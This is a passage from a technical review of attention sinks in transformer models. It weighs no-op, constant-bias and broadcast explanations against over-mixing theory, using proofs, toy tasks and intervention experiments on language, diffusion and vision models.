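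One could test whether the model uses the information by applying Chauhan and colleagues' swap to a full stop that is known to be a sink. The experiment would replace the full stop's value vector after a true statement with the one from a false statement, keep its key so that the attention doesn't move, and check whether the model's later judgements change.

Zhang and colleagues see their account as adding to the earlier ones. In the first version, they propose that the no-op and constant-bias explanations describe the sink on the first token, while tagging describes sinks that form later in the text. This division fits the causal mask, but it is still a hypothesis about typical behaviour. A late sink could equally be a no-op in some heads.

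Research on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods, offers some indirect evidence that some sinks do more than absorb attention. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that detects hallucinations from sink scores, which are computed from attention maps without using the value vectors. The classifier still relies mostly on sinks with long value vectors, so the sinks that help predict whether an answer is false tend to be ones that add something substantial to the output. However, they could be adding a constant, with the sign of hallucination coming from how much attention they receive.

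## Theory and tests of sinks as a brake on over-mixing and rank collapse

A sink can also be useful without supplying content, if it keeps the other tokens from blending into one another. Each attention step adds a weighted average of token vectors to the residual stream, and a deep model repeats this in dozens of layers. Barbero and colleagues argue that so much averaging would make tokens too similar to tell apart, and that models use sinks to slow the mixing. Their argument starts from a theorem about attention layers with nothing to counteract the averaging.

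### What attention does on its own

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied transformers without residual connections or feed-forward networks, so that each layer passes on only its attention output. They put the token vectors in a matrix X with one row per token and measured how far X is from a matrix whose rows are all the same:

res(X) = X − **1**xᵀ

Here **1** is a column of ones and x is the single vector that best approximates all the tokens. If res(X) is zero, every token has the same vector and the matrix has rank 1, which is rank collapse.

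Let r be the size of res(X). For a model with one head per layer, their result amounts to saying that each layer reduces r to at most

c · r³, with c = 4β / √d

where β limits the size of the layer's weight matrices and d is the length of the query vectors. With c = 1 and r = 0.5, the limit is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three.

Averaging with fixed weights would shrink the differences between tokens by a roughly constant factor per layer. Attention can shrink them much faster because its weights depend on how much the tokens differ. Similar tokens have similar queries, so they attend to the same tokens, receive nearly the same average and become even more similar.

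The theorem guarantees collapse only if c · r² is below 1, and c is multiplied by the number of heads. Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside this range. They ran BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet, on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. Without residual connections, the tokens rapidly converged in all three models.

Feed-forward networks can slow the collapse by stretching the remaining differences, and residual connections can prevent it altogether. The simplest example in Dong and colleagues' proof is a model whose value matrices are all zero. Every attention step is then a no-op, so the proof already contains the idea that no-ops keep tokens distinct. (Dong and colleagues also argue that layer normalisation doesn't help, but Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, cite later work in which it can.)

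Ordinary transformers have residual connections, so the theorem doesn't show that they would collapse without sinks. It also leaves open whether over-mixing, a milder form of blending, is a problem for them.

### Two tokens with a residual connection

Tokens can become more alike even with a residual connection. Suppose, for example, that the states of two tokens are single numbers, 3 and 1, and that each token's value is its state. If each token gives half of its attention to itself and half to the other, both receive the average, 2. Adding this to the old states gives 5 and 3.

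The gap between the tokens is still 2, but their mean has doubled from 2 to 4, and it doubles again in each later layer. After ten layers the states are 2,049 and 2,047, and the gap divided by the mean has fallen from 1 to about 0.001. This relative gap matters because layer normalisation rescales token vectors before each attention step, so a small difference between two long vectors becomes hard to detect.

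Now suppose that both tokens give 80% of their attention to a sink with a value of zero and split the remaining 20% equally. Each token receives 0.2 times the mean, so the mean grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer. After ten layers the relative gap is about 0.16, or 160 times as large as without the sink.

The result depends on what the sink contributes. The table compares four cases after ten layers.

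| Sink | Mean of the two tokens | Gap divided by mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,048 | 0.001 |
| Value of zero | 12.4 | 0.16 |
| Constant value of 2 | 53.9 | 0.037 |
| Value equal to the current mean of the tokens | 2,048 | 0.001 |

If the sink's value is constant, the sink still limits how much content two tokens exchange, but adding the same constant to both makes them more alike. If the sink holds the average of the tokens, attending to it is the same as attending to the tokens themselves, so it no longer limits mixing. The first token of a causal model cannot hold this average, but a full stop or an image patch could.

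In the over-mixing theory, sinks therefore limit mixing by keeping updates near zero. This explains why a no-op can be useful, but it gives no reason to think that a sink stores information about the input. A sink that passed on a summary of the text would add to the mixing.

The example also assumes that attention passes on each state unchanged. If the value matrix multiplied each state by −0.5, the mean would halve in each layer and the tokens would become relatively more distinct. So a model can avoid over-mixing without a sink if it learns suitable value matrices.

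### How far a change in one token can spread

Barbero and colleagues distinguish two kinds of collapse. Let xᵢ be the final vector of token *i*, X the matrix of all *n* of them, and Δ a small number. In rank collapse, all tokens are close to their average:

‖X − (1/n)**11**ᵀX‖ < Δ

In representational collapse, only the last two tokens need to be close:

‖xₙ − xₙ₋₁‖ < Δ

The second definition, representational collapse, applies to texts that end with the same token twice, as the text before those two tokens grows longer. If every token is within Δ/2 of the average, any two tokens are within Δ of each other, so rank collapse implies representational collapse. The converse is false because the last two tokens can be alike while the others differ. Barbero and colleagues associate rank collapse with deep models and representational collapse with long texts.

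Both definitions use absolute distances, so neither would detect collapse in the two-token example, where the gap never changes but the tokens end up almost identical in relative terms. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by dividing the distance by the size of X.

To measure mixing, Barbero and colleagues asked how much a small change in token *i* at the input can alter token *j* after L layers. Their bound is

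‖∂xⱼ⁽ᴸ⁾ / ∂xᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ Cᴸ · Σ Ā⁽ᴸ⁾(j, k_{L−1}) · … · Ā⁽²⁾(k₂, k₁) · Ā⁽¹⁾(k₁, i)

Ā(j, k) = Σₕ Aⱼₖ⁽ʰ⁾ + δⱼₖ

- The left side is the sensitivity of token *j* to token *i*. It is large if a small change in *i* causes a large change in *j*.
- C limits how much any one layer can amplify a change, apart from the attention weights. A change passes through L layers, so the bound contains C to the power L.
- The sum runs over all paths from *i* to *j*. A path lists the token that holds the change after each layer: k₁ after the first, k₂ after the second, and so on.
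- Ā(j, k) is the strength of one step, from *k* to *j*. It adds up the attention that *j* gives to *k* in all heads. The term δⱼₖ is 1 if *j* and *k* are the same token and 0 otherwise, and it stands for the residual connection.

A simple example has one head, two layers, and a start marker followed by tokens *a* and *b*. A change in *a* can stay at *a* in the first layer and reach *b* in the second, or reach *b* in the first layer and stay there. Without the marker, *a* attends only to itself, and *b* divides its attention equally between *a* and itself. The two paths contribute 2 · 0.5 and 0.5 · 1.5, for a total of 1.75. If both tokens give 80% of their attention to the marker, the total falls to 1.2 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 1.1 = 0.23.

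The marker appears in neither path because it can't attend to *a*. Attention to it lowers the bound whatever the length of its value vector, so a constant sink would limit sensitivity just as much as an empty one. A sink in the middle of a text may have attended to *a* and can pass on a change in *a*, so it acts as a brake only if its value vector is short or hardly depends on *a*.

The proof holds the attention weights fixed, so the bound describes only how a change to one token spreads through a given attention pattern. In a real model, changing a token also changes its query and key, which can redirect the attention of every later token. Barbero and colleagues omit this effect to keep the formula readable, and they also ignore layer normalisation.

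They infer from the bound that larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. This is reasonable for depth and number of heads, since the sum grows with both, but it doesn't follow directly for text length. With H heads, the strengths of all steps into one token add up to H + 1, because each head's weights sum to 1 and the residual connection adds another 1. The path sum over all possible starting tokens is then (H + 1)ᴸ, whether the text has 100 tokens or 100,000. A longer text has more paths, but they are weaker on average.

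The prediction for long texts needs a further argument, and a paper that Barbero and colleagues cite could supply one. Veličković and colleagues (2024) prove that attention over a whole text cannot stay sharp when the text is much longer than those in training. Heads would then average over more tokens than they should, and a sink could take some of the weight from the extra tokens.

### Changing one word in Gemma 7B

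Barbero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 7B with a paragraph about Shakespeare. They replaced "greatest" with "best" in a sentence calling him the greatest writer in English, which left the number of tokens unchanged. They compared the two versions' token vectors in every layer, with and without the start marker. Without the marker, the change affected other tokens much more strongly, and the attention maps they plotted for four heads were smoother.

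In this experiment, attention can react to the new word, an effect the bound leaves out. But the experiment uses only one word in one paragraph. Besides changing the amount of mixing, removing the marker also takes away its constant contribution and may give the model a kind of input it rarely or never saw in training.

They also asked Gemma to add up increasingly long lists of numbers and measured how far the final token vectors were from their average. The distance was larger with the start marker, and the difference grew with the length of the list, as the theory predicts. However, the start marker's own vector can be far from the others, and if the average includes it, it raises the distance without making the ordinary tokens more distinct. Comparing only the tokens that occur in both versions would avoid this.

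### Sinks in larger models and with longer training texts

Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, changing only the length of the training sequences. Models trained on 128-token sequences developed almost no sinks. Sinks became much more common as the training sequences got longer, then levelled off. All the models reached similar losses. The researchers measured sinks on the first 64 tokens of the same texts for every model, so the trend isn't a result of longer test texts.

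They also compared three sizes of Llama 3.1. The table shows the share of heads that give the start marker more than 80% of their attention on average. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads with a strong sink | Other heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 46% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78% | 28 |

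The percentages fit the prediction, but the last column is more relevant because the bound sums attention over all heads. The number of heads per layer without a strong sink is the same in the 8B and 70B models and higher in the 405B model. So the 70B model seems to offset its additional heads, but neither of the deeper models has the lower count per layer that one might expect if it had to compensate for its depth.

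Neither trend shows that over-mixing is the cause. A model with 16,000 heads can have more specialised heads, which would be dormant most of the time. A longer text may also contain more tokens that are irrelevant to a given head. Guo and colleagues' account of dormant heads could therefore explain both trends even if there were no danger of collapse.

Barbero and colleagues also reason that sinks must be useful because they are so widespread and arise through training without being designed. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for why sinks so often form at the first position. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector and not a mixture of several, which makes the token easy for the model to recognise.

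Kiya and colleagues tested this in five models, on texts without a start marker, by forcing the token at position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer. They measured the share of heads in which position 16 received more than 30% of the attention on average. The share rose from 0.7% to 84% in Llama-2 7B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2 7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. Changing the position information in the first token's key had little effect on the sink at the first token in most models.

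This explains how a trained model can identify the first token, but not how attending to that token helps the model. It is compatible with the over-mixing theory, but it weakens the argument based on how common sinks are, because the causal mask makes the first token easy to recognise in every such model, whatever the model uses it for.

### Removing a start marker that the model relies on

The most striking result in Barbero and colleagues' paper comes from another set of 120-million-parameter models, trained on 30 billion tokens. Some could attend to everything earlier in a training sequence, including text from unrelated documents, while others could attend only within the same document. The table shows the share of heads with a sink on the first token and the loss on new text.

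| Attention in training | Start marker in training | Test text | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier tokens | None | Without marker | 65% | 2.70 |
| All earlier tokens | Always in first position | With marker | 91% | 2.69 |
| All earlier tokens | Always in first position | Without marker | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Same document | None | Without marker | 28% | 2.67 |
| Same document | Before each document | With marker | 83% | 2.67 |
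| Same document | Before each document | Without marker | 50% | 2.68 |

When the marker always came first during training, removing it eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Barbero and colleagues see this as evidence that the model uses the marker to avoid over-mixing. But the model had never processed a sequence without it, so any mechanism that depends on the marker would fail, whether it prevents mixing, supplies a constant or does something else.

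The other rows suggest that the share of heads with sinks has little to do with the loss. A model with sinks in 28% of its heads does as well as one with sinks in 83%. In the last model, removing the marker lowers the share from 83% to 50%, but the loss rises by only 0.01. Performance collapses only when the sinks disappear completely from a model that has always had the marker.

A few sinks may be enough to prevent over-mixing, but the models trained on sequences of 128 tokens show that small models can also do without them, at least on short texts. So do the sinkless sigmoid-attention models in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. The sigmoid models are consistent with the theory, because a sigmoid head can produce a near-zero output by giving every token a small weight. They suggest that if models need protection from over-mixing, small updates of any kind can provide it.

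In Cunningham and Cirone's test on Llama 3.1 8B, shrinking the start marker's already short value vector raised perplexity, which suggests that the marker does more than act as a brake.

### Masking sinks in diffusion language models

If deep transformers in general depend on sinks to prevent over-mixing, removing sinks should also damage models without a causal mask. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three masked diffusion language models. These models start with a sequence of blank tokens and fill them in over many steps. All tokens can attend to each other, so Dong and colleagues' theorem applies to the models' attention layers as it does to BERT's.

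Many of the sinks in these models move. A sink may stay on a full stop, a line break or a blank for several steps and then disappear or reappear elsewhere. In LLaDA-8B, sinks tend to move right as the model fills in the text, while in Dream-7B they often start at the far right and move left.

At each step, Rulli and colleagues found each head's strongest sinks from the previous step and blocked attention to them. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B for comparison.

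| Model | No sinks blocked | One | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 76% | 75% | 73% | 55% |
| Dream-7B | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| MMaDA-8B | 54% | 53% | 54% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Blocking one sink left Llama almost unable to solve the problems but lowered the diffusion models' scores by at most three percentage points. On a programming test, the same change reduced Llama's score from 66% to zero. The scores of LLaDA and MMaDA stayed the same, and Dream's rose from 60% to 64%, a gain close to the margin of error.

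Dream started from the weights of an ordinary autoregressive model, which generates text from left to right. Its tolerance therefore suggests that further training can remove most of the dependence on a single sink.

The comparison doesn't refute the over-mixing theory. Diffusion models often have several sinks, so when one is blocked, the attention may go to another. This would fit the larger losses in LLaDA and MMaDA when ten sinks are blocked. The sinks also move, so a token that was a sink in the previous step may no longer be one when it is blocked.

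The researchers also chose the sinks differently in the two kinds of model, using the attention of all tokens in the diffusion models but only that of the last token in Llama. They point out that a diffusion model fills in the tokens it is most confident about first, so it can postpone those that the missing sink affects. Llama has to generate each token in order.

The experiment does show that diffusion models can lose a sink without their performance collapsing, as Falcon-7B and Pythia-12B can. Testing the theory itself would require measuring whether a diffusion model's tokens become more similar when its sinks are blocked, but Rulli and colleagues measured only accuracy.

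Research on compressing diffusion models points in the same direction, though less directly. In *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the influence of sink tokens on which weights were deleted. When they deleted half of LLaDA's weights with Wanda, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 53.2% with this change and 52.7% without it. With SparseGPT, it was 52.4% with the change and 52.3% without it. So it doesn't seem necessary to consider the sinks when choosing which weights to keep. But the sinks stay in the model, and such small differences are weak evidence about what they do.

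The moving sinks may still be no-ops. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which adds a dedicated sink token to diffusion models, finds that the moving sink consistently has the smallest norm, as in autoregressive models. The paper also suggests that the constant movement makes generation less stable. If so, a diffusion model can benefit from a reliable sink even though it can work without any particular one.

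### Compressed representations in the middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that token representations look more compressed, as if they varied in fewer directions, in the layers where sinks are strongest. This seems to contradict the over-mixing theory, in which sinks keep tokens distinct.

The researchers measured compression with an entropy. They took the matrix X of all token vectors in a layer and calculated its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which show how much the rows extend in each of several perpendicular directions. The entropy is

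H(X) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, with pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σₖ σₖ²

Entropy is high if the rows extend about equally in many directions and close to zero if one direction dominates. In six models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters, entropy dropped in the same early layers where the start token acquired massive activations and many heads began to attend to it.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also proved that massive activations must lower this entropy. Let M be the squared length of the start token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then

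σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the start token. If M is much larger than R, the first singular value dominates, even when α is zero. In the layers with low entropy, they found that αR was small compared with M, so the start token's length accounts for nearly all of the effect.

This resolves most of the apparent conflict, because X includes the start token. Suppose a start token has a vector of length 100 and three ordinary tokens have vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is about 0.004. Without the start token's row, it is 1.58, the highest possible value for three tokens. The one very long vector makes the whole matrix look compressed, even though the ordinary tokens are as distinct as they can be.

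Low entropy in the middle layers is therefore not evidence about whether the ordinary tokens have become alike or stayed distinct. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that linear probes for several classification tasks work best on middle layers, but these probes distinguish between texts, while rank collapse concerns the tokens within a single text.

One of their interventions could provide the missing test. In Llama 3 8B, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the start token. The token's vector stayed within about twice the length of the others, the sinks disappeared, and the entropy of X stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. Removing one huge row should raise the entropy of X whether or not sinks prevent over-mixing. But if they do, the entropy of the ordinary tokens alone should fall when the sinks disappear. Calculating entropy without the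 start token, before and after the intervention, would test this.

Their interpretation agrees with Barbero and colleagues', and several researchers worked on both papers. They divide a model into three phases. In the early layers, heads spread their attention broadly and mix information between tokens. In the middle layers, most attention goes to the start token, whose short value vectors make the updates small, so mixing largely stops. In the last layers, the ordinary tokens' vectors become closer in length to the start token's, and many heads attend to the current or previous token.

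The evidence for the drop in mixing is that the entropy of the attention weights falls sharply after the first few layers. Like other measures based on attention weights alone, entropy can't distinguish attention to an empty start token from attention to a full stop that passes on a summary of the sentence. Some heads in the last layers attend mainly to the current token, which shows that a model can limit mixing without a sink.

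The gpt-oss models offer a way to separate the need for small updates from other uses of the first token, because their heads have a built-in sink that adds nothing to the output. If sinks served only as brakes, the built-in sink would make a first-token sink largely unnecessary. Yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still observed sinks on the first token, particularly in the middle layers. They suspect that gpt-oss uses the first token to supply a constant, which the built-in sink can't do.

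## Controlled tasks and combined tests that separate no-op sinks from broadcast sinks

An attention map can look the same whether a sink adds nothing or sends every token a large vector. Fesser and colleagues worked out how the two cases should differ inside a model, trained small models on tasks that call for one or the other, and looked for the same differences in large vision transformers.

### What should distinguish the two kinds of sink

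Under their first hypothesis, adaptive no-op, a head attends to a sink to leave some tokens unchanged while updating others. The sink's value vector should then be close to zero. Under the second, broadcast, the sink collects information about the whole input and sends it to every token. Its value vector should have an ordinary length, and all tokens should receive nearly the same update.

A short proof makes the first prediction precise. Suppose that several tokens each give the sink at least 1 − ε of their attention, that the head's output for each of them is no longer than δ, and that no value vector is longer than V. Then

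‖vₛ‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

The head's output is the sum of the sink's contribution and the other tokens' contribution, which is at most εV long. If the output is at most δ long, the sink's contribution is at most δ + εV long. Since that contribution is at least (1 − ε)‖vₛ‖ long, ‖vₛ‖ is at most (δ + εV)/(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and V = 5, the limit is 0.55/0.9, or about 0.61. So if a head gives a sink 90% of its attention and still outputs almost nothing, the sink's value vector is at most about an eighth of the maximum allowed length. Most of this limit comes from allowing the sink to cancel the leak from other tokens. Without any leak, the limit would be 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06. Cunningham and Cirone's finding that the start marker in Llama 3.1 8B opposes the other tokens' value vectors would fit this cancellation.

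The limit becomes useless when attention is less concentrated. At ε = 0.5 it rises to 5.1, which is greater than the length of any value vector in the example. An empty sink doesn't guarantee a no-op, because at ε = 0.1 the leak alone can have a length of 0.5.

For a broadcast sink, we can write the updates of all tokens as a matrix with one row per token:

O = a vₛᵀ + leak

Here a is the list of attention weights on the sink. If vₛ has length 5 and ε is 0.1, the sink contributes at least 4.5 to every token and the leak at most 0.5. Every row is then nearly a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix is close to rank one. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 when every row is an exact multiple of one vector. With a no-op sink, the leak can be larger than the sink's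 contribution, so the update needn't be close to rank one.

Neither signature distinguishes a constant broadcast from an input-specific one. For that, one has to compare inputs.

### Adding one vector to every token

An almost rank-one update isn't the same as rank collapse, because it describes only what the head adds, not the tokens themselves. If every token receives the same vector v, the average token also moves by v, and

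(xᵢ + v) − (x̄ + v) = xᵢ − x̄

Each token is therefore exactly as far from the average as before. If some tokens give the sink more weight than others, the distances can change, but leaving the leak aside, the typical distance changes by at most ‖vₛ‖ times the standard deviation of the weights. For a value vector of length 5 and weights with a standard deviation of 0.03, the maximum change is 0.15.

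This result concerns absolute differences between tokens. Adding the same vector at each layer can still make tokens harder to tell apart relative to their overall size, as in the earlier two-token example with a constant sink.

### A task that needs a no-op

In the first toy task, Fesser and colleagues trained a model with one attention head and no feed-forward network on sequences of 32 random vectors. The head had to output each token's own vector, except for tokens whose vectors pointed far enough in a fixed direction. For those, it had to output the vector multiplied by a damping factor, which was zero in the strictest version.

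The model learned to use a sink fastest when about half of the tokens needed damping, but it still learned, more slowly, when only 10% did. A sink formed even when the damped output was small but nonzero, so the task doesn't have to require an exact no-op.

For more detailed tests, they trained a variant in which some tokens had to come out of the layer unchanged and others had to come out as zero, which requires an update that cancels the token's own vector. The model also had a dedicated first token, the same for every input, whose output didn't count towards the loss. After training, tokens that had to stay unchanged put 99.29% of their attention on this first token, while tokens that had to become zero put 1.22% on it. The first token's value vector, measured after the output matrix, had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens.

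There are two ways to make such a sink attract attention when it is needed. Suppose that tokens needing a no-op share a direction, and that the sink also points along it. In a simplified model, the attention score is

λσγ / √d

where λ is how far a token extends along that direction, σ is how strongly the query and key matrices amplify it, γ is the length of the sink's vector and d is the length of the queries and keys. The score grows with σ or with γ, so the model can learn larger weights or give the sink a massive activation. The trained model had amplified one direction much more than a model trained without no-ops. The calculation leaves out layer normalisation, however, so in most modern models a massive activation would have to work mainly by making the sink's vector point in an unusual direction.

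### A task that needs a broadcast

The second toy task uses two layers with one head each, followed by feed-forward networks. In each sequence, the source is the token whose vector has the largest component along a fixed direction. The model must add a rotated copy of the source's vector to all 32 tokens. The source's position changes from one sequence to the next, so the model can't use a fixed first token for this.

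The source token nearly always received the most attention in both layers, with 92.9% in the first and 96.7% in the second. Fesser and colleagues then changed the sinks in both toy models and measured the squared error on the original task.

| Change to the sink | No-op task | Broadcast task, layer 1 | Broadcast task, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Value set to zero | 0.019 | 4.365 | 3.073 |
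| Sink value from another input | 0.019 | 0.102 | 1.949 |
| Ordinary value from another input | 0.500 | 0.255 | 2.013 |
| Attention blocked | 0.144 | 0.589 | 2.269 |

In the no-op task, zeroing the value does no harm, but an ordinary value in the same place does a great deal. The attention weight on the sink is therefore fully able to pass something on, and nothing arrives only because the value is nearly empty. Blocking the sink also does harm, because its attention then goes to tokens with ordinary values. The model thus depends on the sink to keep attention away from the others. (The swap between inputs proves nothing here, since the dedicated token is the same for every input by design.)

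In layer 2 of the broadcast task, the sink carries input-specific content. Replacing its value with the sink value from another input raises the error to 1.949, but lowers the error measured against that other input's answer from 1.914 to 0.230. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value from the other input changes the output by about as much, but moves it away from the other input's answer, raising the error against that answer to 2.123.

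Layer 1 is harder to interpret. Its sink attracts as much attention and zeroing it does even more damage, but replacing its value with the sink value from another input does almost no harm. Someone who had only zeroed the sink would have concluded that it carries the message. Even substituting an ordinary token's value does far less harm than zeroing, so later steps seem to depend mostly on something in the sink's value that all tokens share. Zeroing may also do some of its damage by putting the model in an unfamiliar state.

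The roles of the layers aren't fixed. In another solution that Fesser and colleagues describe, the first layer broadcasts and tokens in the second layer mostly attend to themselves.

### Both kinds of sink in pretrained vision transformers

DINOv2-G has two groups of sinks that match these signatures. The first group, described earlier, has very short value vectors and appears mostly in early to middle layers. Fesser and colleagues also found a second group, with value vectors of ordinary length and updates that are nearly rank one. OpenAI's large CLIP model has the same two groups. The sinks are concentrated in particular heads, so one head in a layer can have a strong sink while another has none.

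In the version of DINOv2-G with registers, the registers are the main sinks. Most register sinks look like no-ops, and a minority look like broadcasts. Training with registers thus seems to move both functions to new tokens instead of removing them. Registers may therefore serve more than one function, even within one model.

Next, they changed the sinks and measured how much the patches' vectors in the last layer changed.

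| Change to the sink | No-op-like sinks | Broadcast-like sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Value set to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Average sink value for that head | Little effect | Much smaller effect than an ordinary value |
| Sink value from another image | Little effect | Much smaller effect than an ordinary value |
| Ordinary value | Much more disruptive | Large effect |
| Attention blocked | Much more disruptive | Large effect |

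The no-op-like sinks behave like the one in the toy task. Zeroing them has little effect and blocking them has much more, so the model apparently uses them to keep attention away from other tokens. This is good evidence for real no-ops in a trained vision model, and it doesn't rest only on the sinks having short value vectors.

The results give less support to the idea that the broadcast-like sinks describe the image. Zeroing these sinks changes the patches a lot, so they clearly add something. But a value from a different image works nearly as well as the original, which Fesser and colleagues take to mean that the shared contribution is largely the same for every image in the heads they tested. This qualifies their description of broadcast as redistributing global information. In terms of the four claims, these sinks make a constant contribution with perhaps a small input-specific part.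 They resemble the sink in layer 1 of the toy broadcast task more than the one in layer 2, whose value carried the answer.

The finding makes it more plausible that the variation Lappe and Giese measured in the registers' contribution to [CLS] comes from changing attention weights and not from the value vectors. But Fesser and colleagues measured changes in the patches, not in [CLS], and only in selected heads, so they may have missed heads that send image-specific values. Small differences in the patches' final vectors could also matter for colour or texture, which Drexlin and colleagues partly recovered from registers.

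### Giving a model other ways to do both jobs

If sinks serve as both no-ops and broadcasters, a model with separate parts for these jobs should need fewer sinks. Fesser and colleagues tested this by training large vision transformers with two additions.

The first is a gate, which multiplies each coordinate of the heads' output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token receiving the update. A head can then suppress its update without attending to an empty token. The second is a global pathway outside the attention step. It takes a weighted average of all tokens, with the same weights for every recipient, and adds the result to each token in an amount that the token itself determines:

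xᵢ → xᵢ + attention update + γᵢ g, with g = Σⱼ πⱼ W xⱼ

The weights πⱼ sum to one, W is a learned matrix, and γᵢ is between 0 and 1. The average doesn't belong to any position in the sequence, so it can't become an attention sink.

With the pathway alone, the most attended token in the second layer still received 91% of the attention on the broadcast task, the same as without the pathway. The researchers therefore added a penalty on the share of the attention update that is common to all tokens. This share is 1 if every token gets the same update and 0 if the updates average to zero. With the penalty, the most attended token received only 6% of the attention, and the error stayed about the same.

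They checked that the message had moved by using a simpler version in which every token receives g at full strength. Removing the second layer's attention update left the error at 0.365, while removing its global pathway raised it to 1.654. Feeding the pathway the average from another input shifted the output towards that input's answer.

Four versions of the vision model were trained for 50 passes through ImageNet with LeJEPA, a method that learns from unlabelled images. A head counted as having a sink in an image if at least 90% of the tokens gave at least half of their attention to the same token. The sink was no-op-like if its value vector was at most 0.2 times as long as the other tokens' average, and broadcast-like if it was at least 0.5 times as long. The last three columns show linear-probe scores for classifying ImageNet pictures and for labelling every pixel in two other datasets.

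| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K | VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 21.2 | 60.1 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 21.6 | 59.5 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 18.1 | 52.7 |
| Gate, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 21.7 | 61.0 |

The gate removed the no-op sinks, as expected if it suppressed updates in their place. But broadcast sinks became about 40 times as common, and more than half of the sinks in this model were on [CLS]. Adding the pathway and penalty reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53. Fesser and colleagues conclude that changing how a model suppresses updates also changes how it communicates shared information.

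A simpler explanation for the rise may be that the count uses the length of the value vector before the gate acts. Once a gate can suppress the output, training no longer needs to shrink the sink's value vector. A head can attend to a sink whose value vector has ordinary length and then multiply the result by almost zero. That head would count as broadcasting while adding almost nothing. Measuring the update after the gate, or repeating the zeroing and swapping tests on the gated model, would show how many of the 3.80 sinks are real broadcasts.

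The fall in no-op sinks is also less impressive than it looks. The ordinary model has fewer than one sink per image in total across the 368 heads in the layers they counted, so it hardly depended on sinks. Under a stricter rule, which requires every token rather than just 90% of them to give the sink at least half of its attention, the ordinary model has only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, leaving almost none for the gate to remove. Broadcast-like sinks still increase under this rule, from 0.02 per image in the ordinary model to 1.56 in the gated one.

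The model with the fewest sinks has the worst probe scores, so removing sinks isn't a good goal in itself. But the experiment can't show that losing sinks caused the low scores, because both models with the penalty also started with the attention and feed-forward updates at full strength, while the other two started with these updates scaled down by a factor of 10,000. This difference may also account for part of the fall from 3.80 to 0.53.

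The differences among the other three models are small, and each result comes from a single training run. In separate, longer runs, Fesser and colleagues trained each design three times, and the ordinary model's VOC score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The combined model's 0.9-point lead over the ordinary one could therefore easily be chance.

The longer runs are therefore better evidence about gates and registers. With ordinary training, the ADE20K and VOC scores averaged 16.6 and 43.8. A gate of the same kind raised them to 18.6 and 48.0, four registers raised them to 18.7 and 49.9, and the two together raised them to 20.0 and 52.2. (These scores come from a different probing procedure, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.) Each addition improved both scores even when the other was present, which suggests that they do partly different things. ImageNet accuracy was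 about 69% in every version, in line with earlier findings that registers help mainly with tasks that depend on location.

### Blocking sinks in image generators

Sinks can shape a model's output without affecting the property that a researcher measures. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator in which image patches and prompt tokens attend to one another. At each denoising step, Wu and Summa found the token that received the most attention in each head and blocked it. These sinks are weak compared with those in language models. Even in layer 12, which had the strongest sinks of the three layers they examined, the top token received only about 9.5% of the attention. Nearly all the sinks were text tokens.

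Blocking the top sink in every head of layer 12 barely affected how well the pictures matched 553 prompts. CLIP-T, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the prompt, fell by 0.0005, which is within the margin of error. Blocking the top five sinks raised it by 0.0011. Wu and Summa treat changes below 0.002 as negligible.

When Wu and Summa blocked the same top token in all heads of layer 12, the pictures changed considerably. LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look and is 0 for identical ones, was 0.347, compared with 0.053 when they blocked a random token. The objects in the prompt were still there, but the layout, viewpoint and style often differed. They conclude that sinks carry structured information about how the picture develops but aren't necessary for matching the prompt.

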